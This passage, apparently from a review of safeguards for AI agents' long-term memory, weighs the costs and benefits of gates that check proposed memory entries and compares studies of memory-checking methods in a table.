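| The gate refuses 42% of good entries, as ConsistencyGate did in long conversations | −$0.23 |
| The gate refuses only 10% of good entries | $0.63 |
| Each bad entry does $10 of harm | −$0.61 |
| Each bad entry does $100 of harm | $5.69 |

When the net value is this close to zero, a small trial can't show whether it is positive. If the gate caught 21 of 30 bad proposals, the 95% interval for d would run from about 52% to 83%, and the net value would range from a loss of $0.27 to a gain of $0.35.

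Using one safeguard can also change the value of another. H depends on how long a bad entry stays in use, so monitoring that halves this time might lower H from $20 to $10, and the gate would no longer pay for itself. An operator who plans to use both should test them together as well as separately.

The formula doesn't measure whether an agent is better off with a memory than without one. In the original example, storing everything is worth $0.70 more per proposal than having no memory, and the gate raises that to $0.79. If each bad entry did $60 of harm, the gate would be worth $2.89 more per proposal than storing everything, but the agent would still lose $0.41 per proposal compared with having no memory.

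Lin and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with agents that kept linked project plans up to date. They compared a rule that stored every proposed change with a stricter one that stored a change only if it and everything it rested on passed a check. On 130 proposals from a DeepSeek model, storing everything broke something that had been correct in 13 cases, and the strict rule did so in none. On 114 proposals from a GLM model, storing everything broke nothing. The strict rule blocked some correct updates, and the average share of wrong items rose from 1.3% to 1.8%. A check that prevents errors with one model may therefore only add them after an upgrade to a more careful model.

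### The main studies side by side

The benefits in this table are not comparable with one another, because the studies used different tasks and baselines.

| Safeguard | Setting | Benefit | Cost | Later harm measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial before storage (Tang and colleagues) | Web, app and other tasks | 3.6% of stored lessons harmful, against 10.6% without look-alikes | 20–40 verifier calls per proposal | Yes, on held-out tasks |
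| Human curation of skills (SkillsBench) | 87 professional tasks | Pass rates up 18–25 points; unchecked self-written skills lowered them by 8–12 | People's time to write and select skills | Only on the task each skill was for |
| Model check against the source (Zhang and Li) | Long conversations | Wrong facts down from 50% to 34.1% of those stored | Five model calls per fact; 42% of correct facts refused | Only on synthetic texts |
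| Sorting for human review (Qi and colleagues) | 120 proposals from one project | Unsafe memories down from 37.1% to 3.2% of those stored automatically | 69% of proposals sent to a person | No |
| Citations checked at use (GitHub Copilot) | Live product | 90% of pull requests merged with memory, 83% without | A few file reads, no significant delay | Not for the citation checks alone |
| Dependency links (Tether, Wang and colleagues) | 60 simulated histories | Objects published despite an upstream failure down from 62% to 0.3% | 21% more tokens for writing memory; 0.63 checks per object | Yes, in simulation |
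| Marking outdated memories (CUPMem, Chao and colleagues) | 400 conflicts in long conversations | Correct answers up from 8.7% to 68.0% | Extra model work for each new piece of information | Yes, through later questions |
| Checking a skill's assumptions (SkillGuard, Fan and colleagues) | 880 pairs of skills and changes | 76% of harmful changes found, no false alarms | About 10,000 tokens per repaired skill | No |
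| Gate based on sources (Zahn and Chana) | Wikipedia facts | Accuracy up from 85.2% to 98.1% | No extra model calls | Yes, through later questions |
| Checking a change and what it rests on (Lin and colleagues) | Simulated project plans | Damaging changes down from 13 of 130 to none with one model | Extra checks; some correct updates blocked | Yes, as damage to other parts of the plan |
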